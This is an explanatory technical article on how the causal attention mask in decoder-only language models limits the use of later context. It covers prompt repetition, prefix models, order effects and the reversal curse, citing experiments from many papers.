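# Backward dependencies in decoder-only language models: why left-to-right training struggles with reversed relations

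## How decoder-only models read and learn text

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text, given what came before. Most large language models today are decoder-only models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token only from the ones before it. This design is efficient to train and run, but it causes two difficulties. First, the model's internal representation of a word in a prompt can't take later words into account, even when they determine what the word means. Second, a model that learned a fact from sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when a question starts from B, a failure called the reversal curse. People use the word "backward" for both difficulties, which can be confusing because they have different causes.

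### Tokens and attention

In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages are more often split into several tokens. For example, a twelve-word German title in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) becomes 27 tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector at every position. The model then uses the final vector at each position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

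Information moves between positions through attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the network behind most current language models, around this operation. Each position's vector yields three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of each position, which gives a score for each. It divides the scores by the square root of the key length d_k, so that they do not grow too large, and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The result is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

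Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

This formula is the same for earlier and later positions. A decoder distinguishes them with the causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to −∞ before the softmax. The exponential of −∞ is zero, so later positions get zero weight.

### What the mask does to "bank"

Take the sentence "The bank was steep and covered in reeds". A human reader knows by "steep", and certainly by "reeds", that this is the side of a river. Under the causal mask, the vectors draw on the following tokens:

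| Position | Tokens that can affect its vector |
| --- | --- |
| The | The |
| bank | The, bank |
| was | The, bank, was |
| steep | The, bank, was, steep |
| reeds | the whole sentence |

Adding layers does not help. The second layer builds the vector for "bank" from first-layer vectors at the same or earlier positions, which contain no information about reeds either, and the same is true of every later layer. So the model computes the same vector for "bank" here as it would in "The bank was robbed on Tuesday".

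Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, illustrate the consequence with the sentences "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The vectors for the first three words are identical in both, so a program that compares the sentences by averaging their vectors will overestimate how similar they are.

The information does reach the model, but only at later tokens. The vector for "reeds" can draw on "bank" and everything in between, so a decoder-only model can continue the sentence with something about a river. In principle, the last token's vector can encode the entire input, but using it as a summary of the text is fragile in practice. Springer and colleagues found that this worked well on their synthetic sentences but poorly once they appended a single random token to each.

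According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), causal masking also biases attention towards early positions, which often receive very high scores even when their content is irrelevant. The tokens with the least preceding context therefore get a large share of the attention.

### Why decoders have the mask

The mask exists mainly because of training. If the model could attend to the next token while learning to predict it, it could copy the answer. With the mask, one pass over a text of a thousand tokens gives about a thousand predictions, each based only on the tokens before it. The mask also saves computation during generation. Since later tokens cannot alter earlier positions, the model can store the keys and values it has computed and reuse them at every step.

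These reasons for using the mask are about efficiency, and a model can still learn to predict the next token without it. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) trained such a model, using full attention among all the tokens so far. This lets the model update its vector for "bank" after reading "reeds", but it must recompute the earlier positions for each new token. The model did better than decoder-only transformers on addition, on learning from examples in the prompt and on language modelling. It also easily performed Count3, a task that a decoder-only transformer cannot perform, as the paper shows both in theory and by experiment.

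The original 2017 transformer was a translation system with two halves: an encoder with full attention, in which every position could attend to every other, and a decoder with the mask. Decoder-only models keep just the masked half. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an encoder lets a word use the words to its right, which a decoder prevents. BERT, an encoder-only model from 2018, learned by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides. Newer models called masked diffusion models extend this bidirectional training so that they can generate text in any order.

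### Next-token prediction and the two ways to split a pair

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model works through billions of tokens of text and predicts each one from those before it. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A gradient step then changes the weights, the numbers that define the network, so as to make that token more likely in that context. Adding up the losses over a text gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text, because of the chain rule of probability:

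p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is one factorisation of the text, a way of splitting its probability into a product of predictions. It is exact, and so is every other order. One could predict the last token first and work back to the beginning, and the product would come out the same. For a pair:

p(A, B) = p(A) · p(B|A) = p(B) · p(A|B)

Both sides describe a single joint distribution, so it may seem that a model which has learned one side must have learned the other.

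A decoder-only model trained on a fact stated in one direction may not learn to answer the question in reverse. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes the invented fact "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Let A be Barrington and B the film. Training on this sentence raises the probability of the film given the director, p(B|A), and makes the director's name a little more likely at the start of a sentence, p(A). But the model never has to predict the name from a context that contains the film, p(A|B), which is what it must do to answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) also explains the directional bias of left-to-right training this way: the sentence reinforces a different conditional probability from the one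 the reverse question needs.

The missing probability does follow from the ones the model has practised, by Bayes' rule. Suppose there are 1,000 directors, all equally likely to come up. After Barrington's name the model gives the film a probability of 0.9, and after each of the other 999 names it gives the film 0.0001. Then

p(A|B) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.90

So the forward knowledge determines the reverse answer almost completely. But this calculation takes a thousand forward queries, one per director, whereas a model answering directly processes the question once and returns whatever its weights give as the next token. Unless training has also shaped the weights for that context, the model will not produce the answer.

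The equation describes a pair of entities, but the model learns a distribution over strings, and "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings. A model could perfectly fit a corpus that contains only the first form and still give the second almost no probability. To give the second form more probability, the model must generalise, which next-token prediction on that corpus does not directly reward.

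### Knowledge in the prompt and knowledge in the weights

A model can answer from parametric or contextual knowledge. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) defines parametric knowledge as what training has encoded in the weights. Contextual knowledge is what the prompt supplies, such as a document or a statement by the user. Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting changes only the context and the activations (the vectors the network computes as it runs), not the weights, and that whatever the model learns this way is lost when the conversation ends.

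Models reverse relations far better when the original statement is in the prompt than when they have only seen it in training. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, prompts containing statements like the one about Barrington and three worked examples, then asked for the reverse. All four model sizes scored at least 96.67%. When the models had been trained on such statements but didn't have them in the prompt, they scored close to zero. They could evidently make the inference, but they had no way to get from the film to a fact stored under the director's name.

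In ordinary use, models draw on both the prompt and their training. Augenstein reports that models often ignore the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training, and that false context, oddly, overrides permanent facts more easily than facts that change regularly. It is therefore hard to tell which source produced a correct answer about a real celebrity, so tests of reversal are easier to interpret when they use fictional people.

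### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. Given a word problem about two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8, the model might write that 2 × 16 = 32, then that 2 × 8 = 16, and then give the total of 48. Users originally had to ask for this, with worked examples or an instruction such as "let's think step by step". Developers now train models to do it by default, and often call the result "thinking".

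A decoder-only model can write intermediate tokens before its answer. It generates each one as it generates any other text, by appending the previous token to the context and predicting the next. The extra tokens let the model run more computation in sequence, whereas a transformer that answers immediately has only as many sequential steps as it has layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that with T intermediate tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T gates can solve. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not guarantee that training will find them.

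The intermediate text also comes after the whole prompt, so the mask lets the model use every word of the question when writing it. If the model can recall a fact and write it down there, the fact becomes part of the context, where the model can easily reverse it.

### Two problems with one name

*Question Tokens Deserve More Attention* (Han, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "backward dependency" for a case in which understanding an earlier part of a question requires information that appears later. In one of its examples, a word problem says that Carmen needs 15 minutes for a crossword, then revises the figure to 10. By the time the model reaches the correction, it has already computed its vectors for "15 minutes" and cannot change them. A milder case is "The bank was steep and covered in reeds", where the words that clarify the meaning of "bank" come after it.

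The reversal curse involves no such dependency. In the question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?", no later word corrects an earlier one, and the model may represent every token accurately and still be unable to retrieve Barrington's name. The Carmen problem requires no stored fact about Carmen and comes from limits on what the network can compute while it reads, with its weights fixed. The Barrington problem comes from what earlier gradient updates left in those weights. Berglund and colleagues call such an update "myopic" because it depends on predicting B given A, and not on later having to predict A from B.

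This is why a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Springer and colleagues showed that repeating a prompt lets the early words of the second copy attend to all of the first, so the model can use the words that follow "bank" to interpret its second occurrence. Repeating the question of who directed the film doesn't supply the missing fact. Training on a sentence that begins with the film and ends with Barrington's name should repair that one fact, but the vector for "bank" will be as ambiguous as before. Removing the mask while still predicting only the next token ought to help with "bank" but not with Barrington, since the model would still never be trained to predict his name from the film. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) support this reading in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Across four reversal benchmarks, they found that models could answer in reverse only if the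 training signal explicitly made the source entity a prediction target.

A masked diffusion model has full attention and also learns to predict tokens from what follows them. If it handles reversed questions better than a decoder-only model, the comparison alone cannot show which of these two differences is responsible.

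## When an earlier part of a prompt depends on a later part

In the Carmen problem, the model has already cached the keys and values for "15 minutes" when it reaches the correction to 10, and those for the words in between may also reflect the old figure. If the problem mentions before the correction that Carmen spends twice as long on her sudoku, the vectors for that sentence may encode something like 30 minutes.

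Later positions can still attend to both numbers, but the model can only combine them in later layers. Each layer's input is the previous layer's output, so if the model needs ten layers at the token "10" to determine that this number replaces another, later positions can use that result only from layer 11 on. In a 32-layer model, that leaves 22 layers to redo the sudoku and anything else that depended on the 15. With full attention, the positions for "15 minutes" and for the sudoku could update their vectors in parallel, and the final position would only have to retrieve the results.

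How serious a handicap this is depends on how much a model can do in the positions and layers that remain.

### What the mask provably rules out

Ewer and colleagues, who trained next-token predictors without the mask (encoders), also compared them mathematically with masked decoders. With a single layer, the two are equivalent, because the last position attends to every other position in both designs and the tokens' initial vectors don't depend on context. From the second layer on, the last position attends to vectors that earlier layers have updated, and the mask affects those updates. For any depth of two layers or more, Ewer and colleagues prove that some decoders compute functions that no encoder reproduces exactly. They also prove that some encoders compute functions that no decoder reproduces exactly, provided the decoder marks token positions in the usual way. So full attention isn't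 simply more powerful than masked attention. These theorems are about exact equality over arbitrary real-valued inputs, which Ewer and colleagues concede is not very realistic. A language model has a finite vocabulary and only needs to be approximately right.

Their Count3 task is closer to the Carmen problem. Given n whole numbers, the model must count the pairs that, together with the last number, add up to a multiple of n, and report that count modulo n. For the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, n is 4 and the last number is 3, so a pair must add up to 1 or 5. Only 2 and 3 do, in either order, so the answer is 2. If the last number were 2 instead, pairs would have to add up to 2 or 6. In an encoder, each position can use the last number to find its own partners, and the last position adds up the results. In a decoder, the earlier positions have no access to the last number, so the last position has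 to find all the pairs.

The proof that decoders cannot do this assumes that any algorithm for Count3 needs either time proportional to n² after seeing the last number, or working memory proportional to n whose contents are specific to that n. Ewer and colleagues don't prove this assumption, though it holds for the two algorithms they consider optimal. If it is true, a decoder of fixed width needs a number of layers proportional to n, while an encoder needs only a constant number. A decoder that first writes out about n intermediate tokens is not subject to this limit. In experiments with sequences of 64 numbers, small decoders failed completely, while small encoders were nearly perfect. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B also struggled, even when the prompt included code for solving the task.

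Ewer and colleagues then changed the task so that the pairs had to match the first number rather than the last, and both designs got over 99% of sequences entirely right. However, they also fixed the modulus at 128 and asked only whether a matching pair exists. Both of those changes also make the task easier for a decoder, so order may not have been the whole problem.

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, analysed prompts that contain worked examples, each with an input x and a label y, followed by a new input whose label the model must predict. They studied simplified transformers, without the softmax, whose weights they chose so that each layer performs one step of gradient descent on a linear regression. With full attention among the n examples, all positions share a single weight vector w, and each layer moves it so as to reduce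 the errors on all the examples:

w ← w + (η/n) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢᵀ

Here η is the step size. As the number of layers grows, w converges to the least-squares solution, the best possible fit. Under the causal mask, example j can attend only to examples 1 to j, so each position ends up with its own weight vector:

wⱼ ← wⱼ + (η/n) Σᵢ₌₁ʲ (yᵢ − wᵢ xᵢ) xᵢᵀ

The new input comes last and can attend to every example. But the error it gets from example i is the error of wᵢ, which does not depend on the examples after i.

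As a toy case, suppose that every input is 1 and the labels are 4, 6 and 11. The best single prediction is their mean, 7, and the version with full attention converges to it. In the causal version, the first position settles at 4, where its own error is zero, the second at 6 and the third at 11. The new input uses the third position's weights, so the model predicts 11, the last label, rather than the mean.

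Ding and colleagues prove that the causal version isn't guaranteed to reach the best fit even with infinitely many examples. Their proof covers one particular choice of weights, and a trained model might well find a better algorithm, for instance by doing more of the computation at the last position. But the causal version also did consistently worse in their experiments, which included ordinary transformers and Google's T5 and PaLM 2 models. The toy case also suggests that a causal model should be sensitive to the order of its examples. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that, on a sentiment task and a test of general knowledge, the order of the examples affected causal models more than models with full attention over the prompt.

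### Putting the passage after the answer options

Reordering a prompt without changing its text is another way to test the mask's effect on real models. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 decoder-only models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.26% accuracy when the passage came before the question and its four options, and 54.54% when it came after them, which is almost exactly what they scored without the passage.

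The results did not support two other explanations. The first was that the models were less used to prompts with the passage last. Ok and Lee expected instruction-tuned models to have seen more prompts with the passage first, so under this explanation those models should show a larger gap than base models. The two gaps were nearly equal, at 14.12 and 14.70 points, and five worked examples with the passage last raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The second explanation was that the models had forgotten the options by the end of the passage. When asked to repeat the options, they got 94.7% right, slightly more than with the passage first.

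Ok and Lee then intervened on the models directly.

| Prompt order | Intervention | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage, question, options | none | 69.26% |
| Passage, question, options | options blocked from attending to the passage | 42.46% |
| Question, options, passage | none | 54.54% |
| Question, options, passage | option vectors replaced with those from the other order | 60.49% |
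| Question, options, passage | options repeated after the passage | 62.76% |

Blocking the options from attending to the passage lowered accuracy far more than moving the passage did, though the effects should be similar if both changes do the same thing. The difference comes mainly from the eleven Qwen models, where the block lowered accuracy by about 40 points on average and several models dropped to chance. In the six Llama models it lowered accuracy by about 13 points, the same as the change of order, and in the four Gemma models by about 11. So the block probably breaks something else in the Qwen models, while the results for the other two families fit the explanation well. By contrast, replacing the option vectors helped most of the Qwen and Gemma models but lowered the Llama average by about a point.

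The evidence from other kinds of model is also mixed. Encoder-only models such as BERT had no gap, but they scored between 21% and 24% on four-option questions, which is about chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Flan-T5, which processes the whole prompt in an encoder, is better evidence because it answers competently, and its gap was 2.3 points. Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters, had almost no gap. FalconMamba, which has no attention mechanism but processes text strictly from left to right, had a gap of 18.5 points. The gap therefore seems to depend on the direction of processing rather than on attention itself.

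When the passage comes last, its tokens can attend to the options before it, so the mask allows a model to work out, at the relevant sentence, that the sentence supports option B. Ok and Lee therefore go too far when they argue that the model has to compare the passage with the options in a single step, at the final position. The mask only prevents the vectors of the options from containing information about the passage. Models could make the comparison while reading the passage but mostly don't, presumably because of what they learned in training.

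The mask doesn't explain all the variation in the gap either. The gap was 22.4 points when the correct answer was option A and 9.9 when it was option D, even though no option can attend to a passage that follows it. The gap was also much larger on RACE, a set of school reading exams, than on SciQ's science questions or LogiQA's logic puzzles. Ok and Lee attribute this to RACE's longer passages. But the models scored 87% on SciQ with the passage last, so they hardly needed the passage, and on LogiQA they weren't far above chance in either order.

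The effect also appears in larger models and in tasks other than multiple choice. Gemini 3 Flash, with its thinking mode off, scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with it last, and prompting it to think step by step reduced the gap from 11.84 points to 1.97. In another test, ten of the open models had to find an answer in five retrieved passages, only one of which contained it. Putting the question after the passages instead of before them raised their F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by about 15 points.

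### Backward dependencies in word problems

Han and colleagues, in a paper now titled *Read Before You Think*, measured how often ordinary questions contain backward dependencies. In GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, they found at least one in 92.58% of the questions, and an average of 2.08 per question. Accuracy fell as the number of dependencies rose, both with and without a chain of thought. The researchers also created dependencies artificially by inserting conditions marked "Revise" that change an earlier figure, as in the Carmen problem.

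The evidence that the dependencies cause the errors is weaker than it is for Ok and Lee's reordering. GPT-4 labelled the questions, so the 92.58% depends on what GPT-4 counts as needing later information. That could include almost any pronoun, or any quantity whose purpose becomes clear only when the question is asked. Only about one question in thirteen has no dependency, which leaves few for comparison. Questions with many dependencies are also likely to be longer and need more steps, which would make them harder for any reader.

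The inserted revisions avoid some of this, since the underlying problem stays the same. But they lengthen the question, add a second number that a careless reader might use, and sound strange in a maths exercise. People would probably make more mistakes on them too. A better control would use the same words and numbers but put the correction before the original figure, to test whether accuracy recovers.

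Han and colleagues also designed a family of prompts called Step-by-Step Reading (SSR), which instruct the model to go through the question piece by piece and refer back to the relevant parts as it reasons. The most elaborate version, SSR++, also has the model revisit earlier parts in light of later ones. The model scored 96.66% on GSM8K with SSR++ and 94.91% with an ordinary chain of thought, so SSR++ removed about a third of the errors. The improvement fits their account, but SSR++ also makes the model write more and repeat much of the question, so the improvement may not come from better handling of backward dependencies.

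Another of their experiments suggests that some of the benefit of repeating a question may come from attending more to it, regardless of order. They multiplied Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the question's tokens, without adding any text, and its accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, rose from 25.30% to 30.43%. This doesn't change the mask, so earlier words still can't use later ones. The best multiplier differed between datasets, from 1.2 to 3.0.

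### Why a second copy helps

When a prompt contains "The bank was steep and covered in reeds" twice, the second "bank" can draw on "reeds" in the first copy. The same goes for every other word in the second copy, while the first copy stays as it was:

| | Can attend in the first copy to | Can attend in the second copy to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A word in the first copy | itself and earlier words | nothing |
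| A word in the second copy | every word | itself and earlier words |

The second copy therefore has access to the full text, even though the mask is still in place. This isn't quite the same as full attention, because the second "bank" reads a vector for "reeds" that the model computed from the ambiguous first "bank", and only a third copy could use the second copy's improved vectors. The model must also have learned to use the repetition. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026), which applies repetition to tasks such as labeling each word, argues that models need fine-tuning on repeated text to exploit it fully.

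Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried the simplest version, sending the entire prompt twice with nothing in between. They tested two models each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with DeepSeek V3, on seven benchmarks. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks both with the question first and with the options first, for 70 tests in all. They counted a difference as a win or a loss if it was significant at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about three or four of each. Without reasoning, repetition had 47 wins and no losses.

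Fourteen of those tests come from two tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the method at its best. In one, NameIndex, the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got this right 21.33% of the time without repetition and 97.33% with it. This makes sense because when the model processes the first copy of the list, nothing yet indicates that the names need to be numbered, while in the second copy each name comes after the question. Even if repetition won all 14, it must also have won at least 33 of the other 56 tests, which use standard benchmarks.

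To check that the benefit didn't come from the extra length, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompts with full stops until they were as long as the repeated ones. Padding didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more positions to compute in. It could still come from attending more to the question, which full stops don't provide. In multiple-choice prompts, repetition helped more when the options came before the question, so that the model first processed the options before seeing the question. This difference is expected if repetition helps by working around the causal mask. It is less clear why a general increase in attention to the prompt would help more in one order than in the other.

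When Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They expected this, because reasoning often begins by restating the question. Repetition is therefore less useful in practice now that so many models reason by default.

Earlier studies of repetition had mixed results. According to Leviathan and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that asking a model to re-read the question improved its reasoning, whereas Shaier (2024) found no gain from repeating only the question part of a prompt. Unlike Leviathan and colleagues, Xu and colleagues saw gains with a chain of thought, perhaps because Xu and colleagues' models were less likely to restate the question on their own. Shaier's result would make sense if the question came after the context, because the question's tokens could already attend to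 the context the first time, and the context's tokens still couldn't attend to either copy of the question.

Repetition also helps when the model is used to produce an embedding, the vector that represents a text in a search engine, rather than an answer. Springer and colleagues fed each text to the model twice and built the embedding from the second copy only. According to *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026), these embeddings did substantially better than single-pass ones at retrieval and at judging similarity. The gain is easier to attribute to the mask here, because the model doesn't have to generate an answer and the early words of the second copy contribute directly to the embedding.

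### Repeating less

Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt usually didn't slow models down, because a model processes its prompt in parallel and the answers were no longer than before. The exception was very long prompts to Anthropic's models. But two copies of a prompt need twice the cache memory and four times as many comparisons between tokens as one copy, which becomes a problem for long documents.

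Widjaja and colleagues repeat only the tokens that the model found hardest to predict, because they reason that the surrounding text gives the least information about them. Measuring each token's predictability normally takes a full pass through the model, so they train a small network to estimate it from the vectors at an intermediate layer. The model processes the prompt up to that layer, the network picks the 15% of tokens it rates hardest to predict, and these are added to the end of the prompt after an instruction to pay attention to them.

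On Qwen 2.5 3B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 66.9% with the plain prompt, 68.5% with full repetition and 68.3% with PartRep. PartRep used 59.4% of the cache that full repetition uses and 79.0% of the computation for processing the prompt. Compared with no repetition, it raises accuracy by 1.4 points but uses about 19% more cache and 60% more computation. It also requires training a separate selection network for each model.

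Full repetition lowered two of the three models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Qwen fell from 62.5% to 60.3% and Gemma 4 E4B from 74.0% to 72.9%, while Llama 3.2 3B gained slightly. PartRep improved all three, though Llama gained only 0.2 points. These models are much smaller than most of those Leviathan and colleagues tested, which may be why the results are less uniformly positive. Appending the model's own summary of the prompt gave Qwen an average of 67.9%, so most of the benefit doesn't require an exact copy, though generating the summary took more computation than repeating everything.

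Leviathan and colleagues suggest keeping only the second copy in the cache, which would make generation as efficient as without repetition. Widjaja and colleagues tested this on Qwen and found that the average score fell to 64.4%, lower than with the plain prompt. The GSM8K score fell from 84.2% to 76.6%. Either the model still relies on the first copy when it writes its answer, or removing half the cache disrupts it in some other way.

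More copies of the prompt aren't always better. Leviathan and colleagues found that three copies often did substantially better than two on NameIndex and their other custom task, but about the same on most others. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) describes a more artificial experiment, which repeated a single word up to 30 times and measured how likely the model was to produce it in the following sentence. In all 13 models, the probability of a typical word peaked and then fell with more copies. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the average probability was 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after thirty. Two of the 13 models were encoders with full attention, so the causal mask can't be the cause. Thirty copies of one word are very different from two copies of a prompt, but the result is a reason not to assume that repetition keeps helping.

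### Full attention over the prompt

A prefix language model removes the mask from the prompt and keeps it for the output. "Bank" can then attend to "reeds" without a second copy. The prompt stays the same during generation, so the model can compute the prompt's keys and values once and reuse them, just as a decoder-only model does. It needs far less computation than the design of Ewer and colleagues, which redoes all the attention for each new token. Generating 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons per layer with a cache and about 330 million without one.

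Full attention over the prompt makes caching difficult when the prompt grows. In a conversation, each new user message changes the vectors of everything before it. The model must either recompute the whole conversation at every turn or keep the old vectors, which contain no information from later messages. The same problem arises when thousands of users share the same opening instructions. A decoder-only model can process these instructions once and reuse the result for everyone, but with full attention the instructions' keys and values depend on what each user writes next.

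Training a prefix model is also less efficient in theory. Because the model can see the whole prefix, it can't usefully learn to predict the tokens in it, so only the rest of the text contributes to the loss. If the prefix is half of a 1,000-token text, one pass gives about 500 predictions instead of 1,000. *CodeGen2* (2023) tested whether this slows learning by training a prefix model and a causal one on Python code for the same number of steps. It found surprisingly little slowdown, and after the first 100,000 steps the two models did about equally well on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Full attention over the prompt therefore brought no visible advantage on this test.

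Other comparisons had mixed results. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports on models trained partly with the causal mask and partly with full attention on a masked objective. Switching to full attention over the prompt at test time, without further training, improved most of them by over one percentage point. The model in *Project Ariadne* (2026), which plans how to synthesise a molecule, did worse with full attention over the prompt. When it was given only the target molecule, its first suggestion was right for 22.5% of 160 test cases with the causal mask and 13.8% with full attention. The causal version also did better with every other kind of prompt in the comparison. Ewer and colleagues also tried a prefix model on Count3, and it did only slightly better than a decoder. This isn't surprising, because only the first 16 of the 64 numbers were in the prefix and the mask still applied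 to the rest.

Most of these tests don't isolate the cases where full attention should matter. A programming problem usually states the task before the details, and a prompt containing only one molecule may have few backward dependencies like those in Carmen's crossword. Full attention helps most clearly when the order is awkward by design, as in Ding and colleagues' regression examples or Ok and Lee's misplaced passages. With the misplaced passages, Flan-T5 lost 2.3 points and decoder-only models lost 14.7.

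Removing the mask from an existing decoder-only model can work poorly because the model's weights have adapted to vectors computed with the mask in place. *Causal2Vec* (2025) found that many models do not benefit from the change when used for embeddings, and that most of the published successes rely on a single model, Mistral 7B. For the same reason, *PreDiff-LM* (2026), which converts a decoder-only model into a masked diffusion model, keeps the mask on the prompt and removes it only from the text being generated. *Causal2Vec* leaves the mask in place and uses a small encoder to compress the whole text into one extra token. This token is placed at the start of the input so that every word can attend to it.

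## Facts learned in one order and asked for in the other

When a model is asked "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" without any context, it has to answer from its weights. Whether it succeeds depends to a surprising degree on whether the film's title or the director's name came first in the text it learned from.

### What counts as a failure to reverse

The source is the entity that comes first in a training statement, and the target is the one that follows it. In "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", Barrington is the source and the film is the target. A direct question asks for the target ("What did Daphne Barrington direct?"), and a reverse question asks for the source ("Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?"). A model shows the reversal curse if, after training on a fact in one order, it can answer direct questions about that fact but not reverse ones.

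Berglund and colleagues describe this as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A", which is not quite right because "John is tall" doesn't imply "tall is John". *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that few sentences in natural language can be turned round without a change of meaning. Someone who compares mental illness to physical illness, for instance, is making a different point from someone who compares physical illness to mental illness.

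Jeon and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the test in terms of a relation R and its inverse R⁻¹, as *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) did. The model learns A R B and must then answer a question about B R⁻¹ A. If R is "is the director of", R⁻¹ is "has as its director". A model is right not to reverse a fact that doesn't support the reversed statement. Models can also reverse too much. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) taught BERT 250 symmetric relations, for which A R B always implied B R A, mixed with 250 relations without that pattern. BERT also treated 85.15% of the relations without the pattern as symmetric.

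Berglund and colleagues also claim that training a model on "n is d", where n is a name and d a description, does not make n a likelier answer when the question gives d. In this strong form of the curse, p(n | d) is no higher than p(n′ | d), where n′ is some other name picked at random. A model could fail in a milder way if training raised the probability of the correct name a thousandfold but still left it below that of some wrong name.

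The strong form is a failure even when the sentences aren't symmetric. If a good predictor has learned that John is tall and is asked to name someone tall, it should give John a slightly higher probability than a name it has learned nothing about, though many other answers would be correct. Berglund and colleagues make a similar statistical argument. A language model predicts what people write, not what is true, so failing to produce "B is A" doesn't prove that it failed to deduce it. But people often state the same fact in both orders, so a model that had learned this pattern would give the second order a higher probability after learning the first.

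### Invented celebrities

The main evidence comes from facts that no model could have known beforehand. Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions of celebrities and paired them at random. Their training set had 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first, and 30 in both orders, but in separate documents. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, which made 3,600 short documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these (that is, continued its training) and then tested it with ten new phrasings per fact. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

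| Order in training | Direct questions | Reverse questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because answers had to match word for word, which is harder for a long description than for a name.

Berglund and colleagues included the 30 facts in both orders to show the model that such facts can appear either way round, but neither this nor anything else they tried helped. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero when they changed the learning rate and batch size, and when they used Llama 7B instead of GPT-3. They also trained the smallest GPT-3 model on 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each. It scored 99.9% on direct questions about the description-first facts and 0.0% on reverse questions of either kind.

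To test the strong form, they compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name for each of the 30 name-first facts. They ran this test on four model sizes, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one.

The random name had the higher average in 11 of the 12 runs, which suggests that the baseline was hard to beat. The random names came from the fine-tuning data. If some of them belonged to description-first facts, the model had been trained to produce those names after a description. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and saw this effect directly. They scored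 the correct name against three others, and it almost never scored highest, although chance would give 25%. The model always gave higher scores to names it had been trained to produce as answers. This bias could hide a small rise in the probability of the correct name, so comparing only names from the name-first group would be fairer. Still, any such rise was clearly too small to produce correct answers.

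Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern with a different kind of statement. They trained Llama models on instructions for answering questions such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" For some models the instruction gave the question first ("Answer … with 'Charlotte's Web'"), and for others it gave the answer first ("Answer with 'Charlotte's Web' when you see …"). For 1,000 of the 1,100 questions, the training data also included the question followed directly by its answer. On the remaining questions, the question-first models scored above 80% and the answer-first models below 7%. Even those few correct answers were probably lucky guesses, helped by the answers being related in meaning to the questions. This experiment is useful because it doesn't depend on the meaning of "is", and because the 1,000 examples showed the models how to follow the instructions.

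### Order or meaning

In 2023, commenters on the linguistics blog Language Log suggested that the models may have failed because they had not learned that the facts were reversible. "Socrates is a man" puts Socrates in a group and can't be reversed, so a model that doesn't reverse sentences might be correct not to. Other commenters replied that Berglund and colleagues' descriptions use the definite article. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" implies that the work has only one composer, so the question of who composed it has only one answer.

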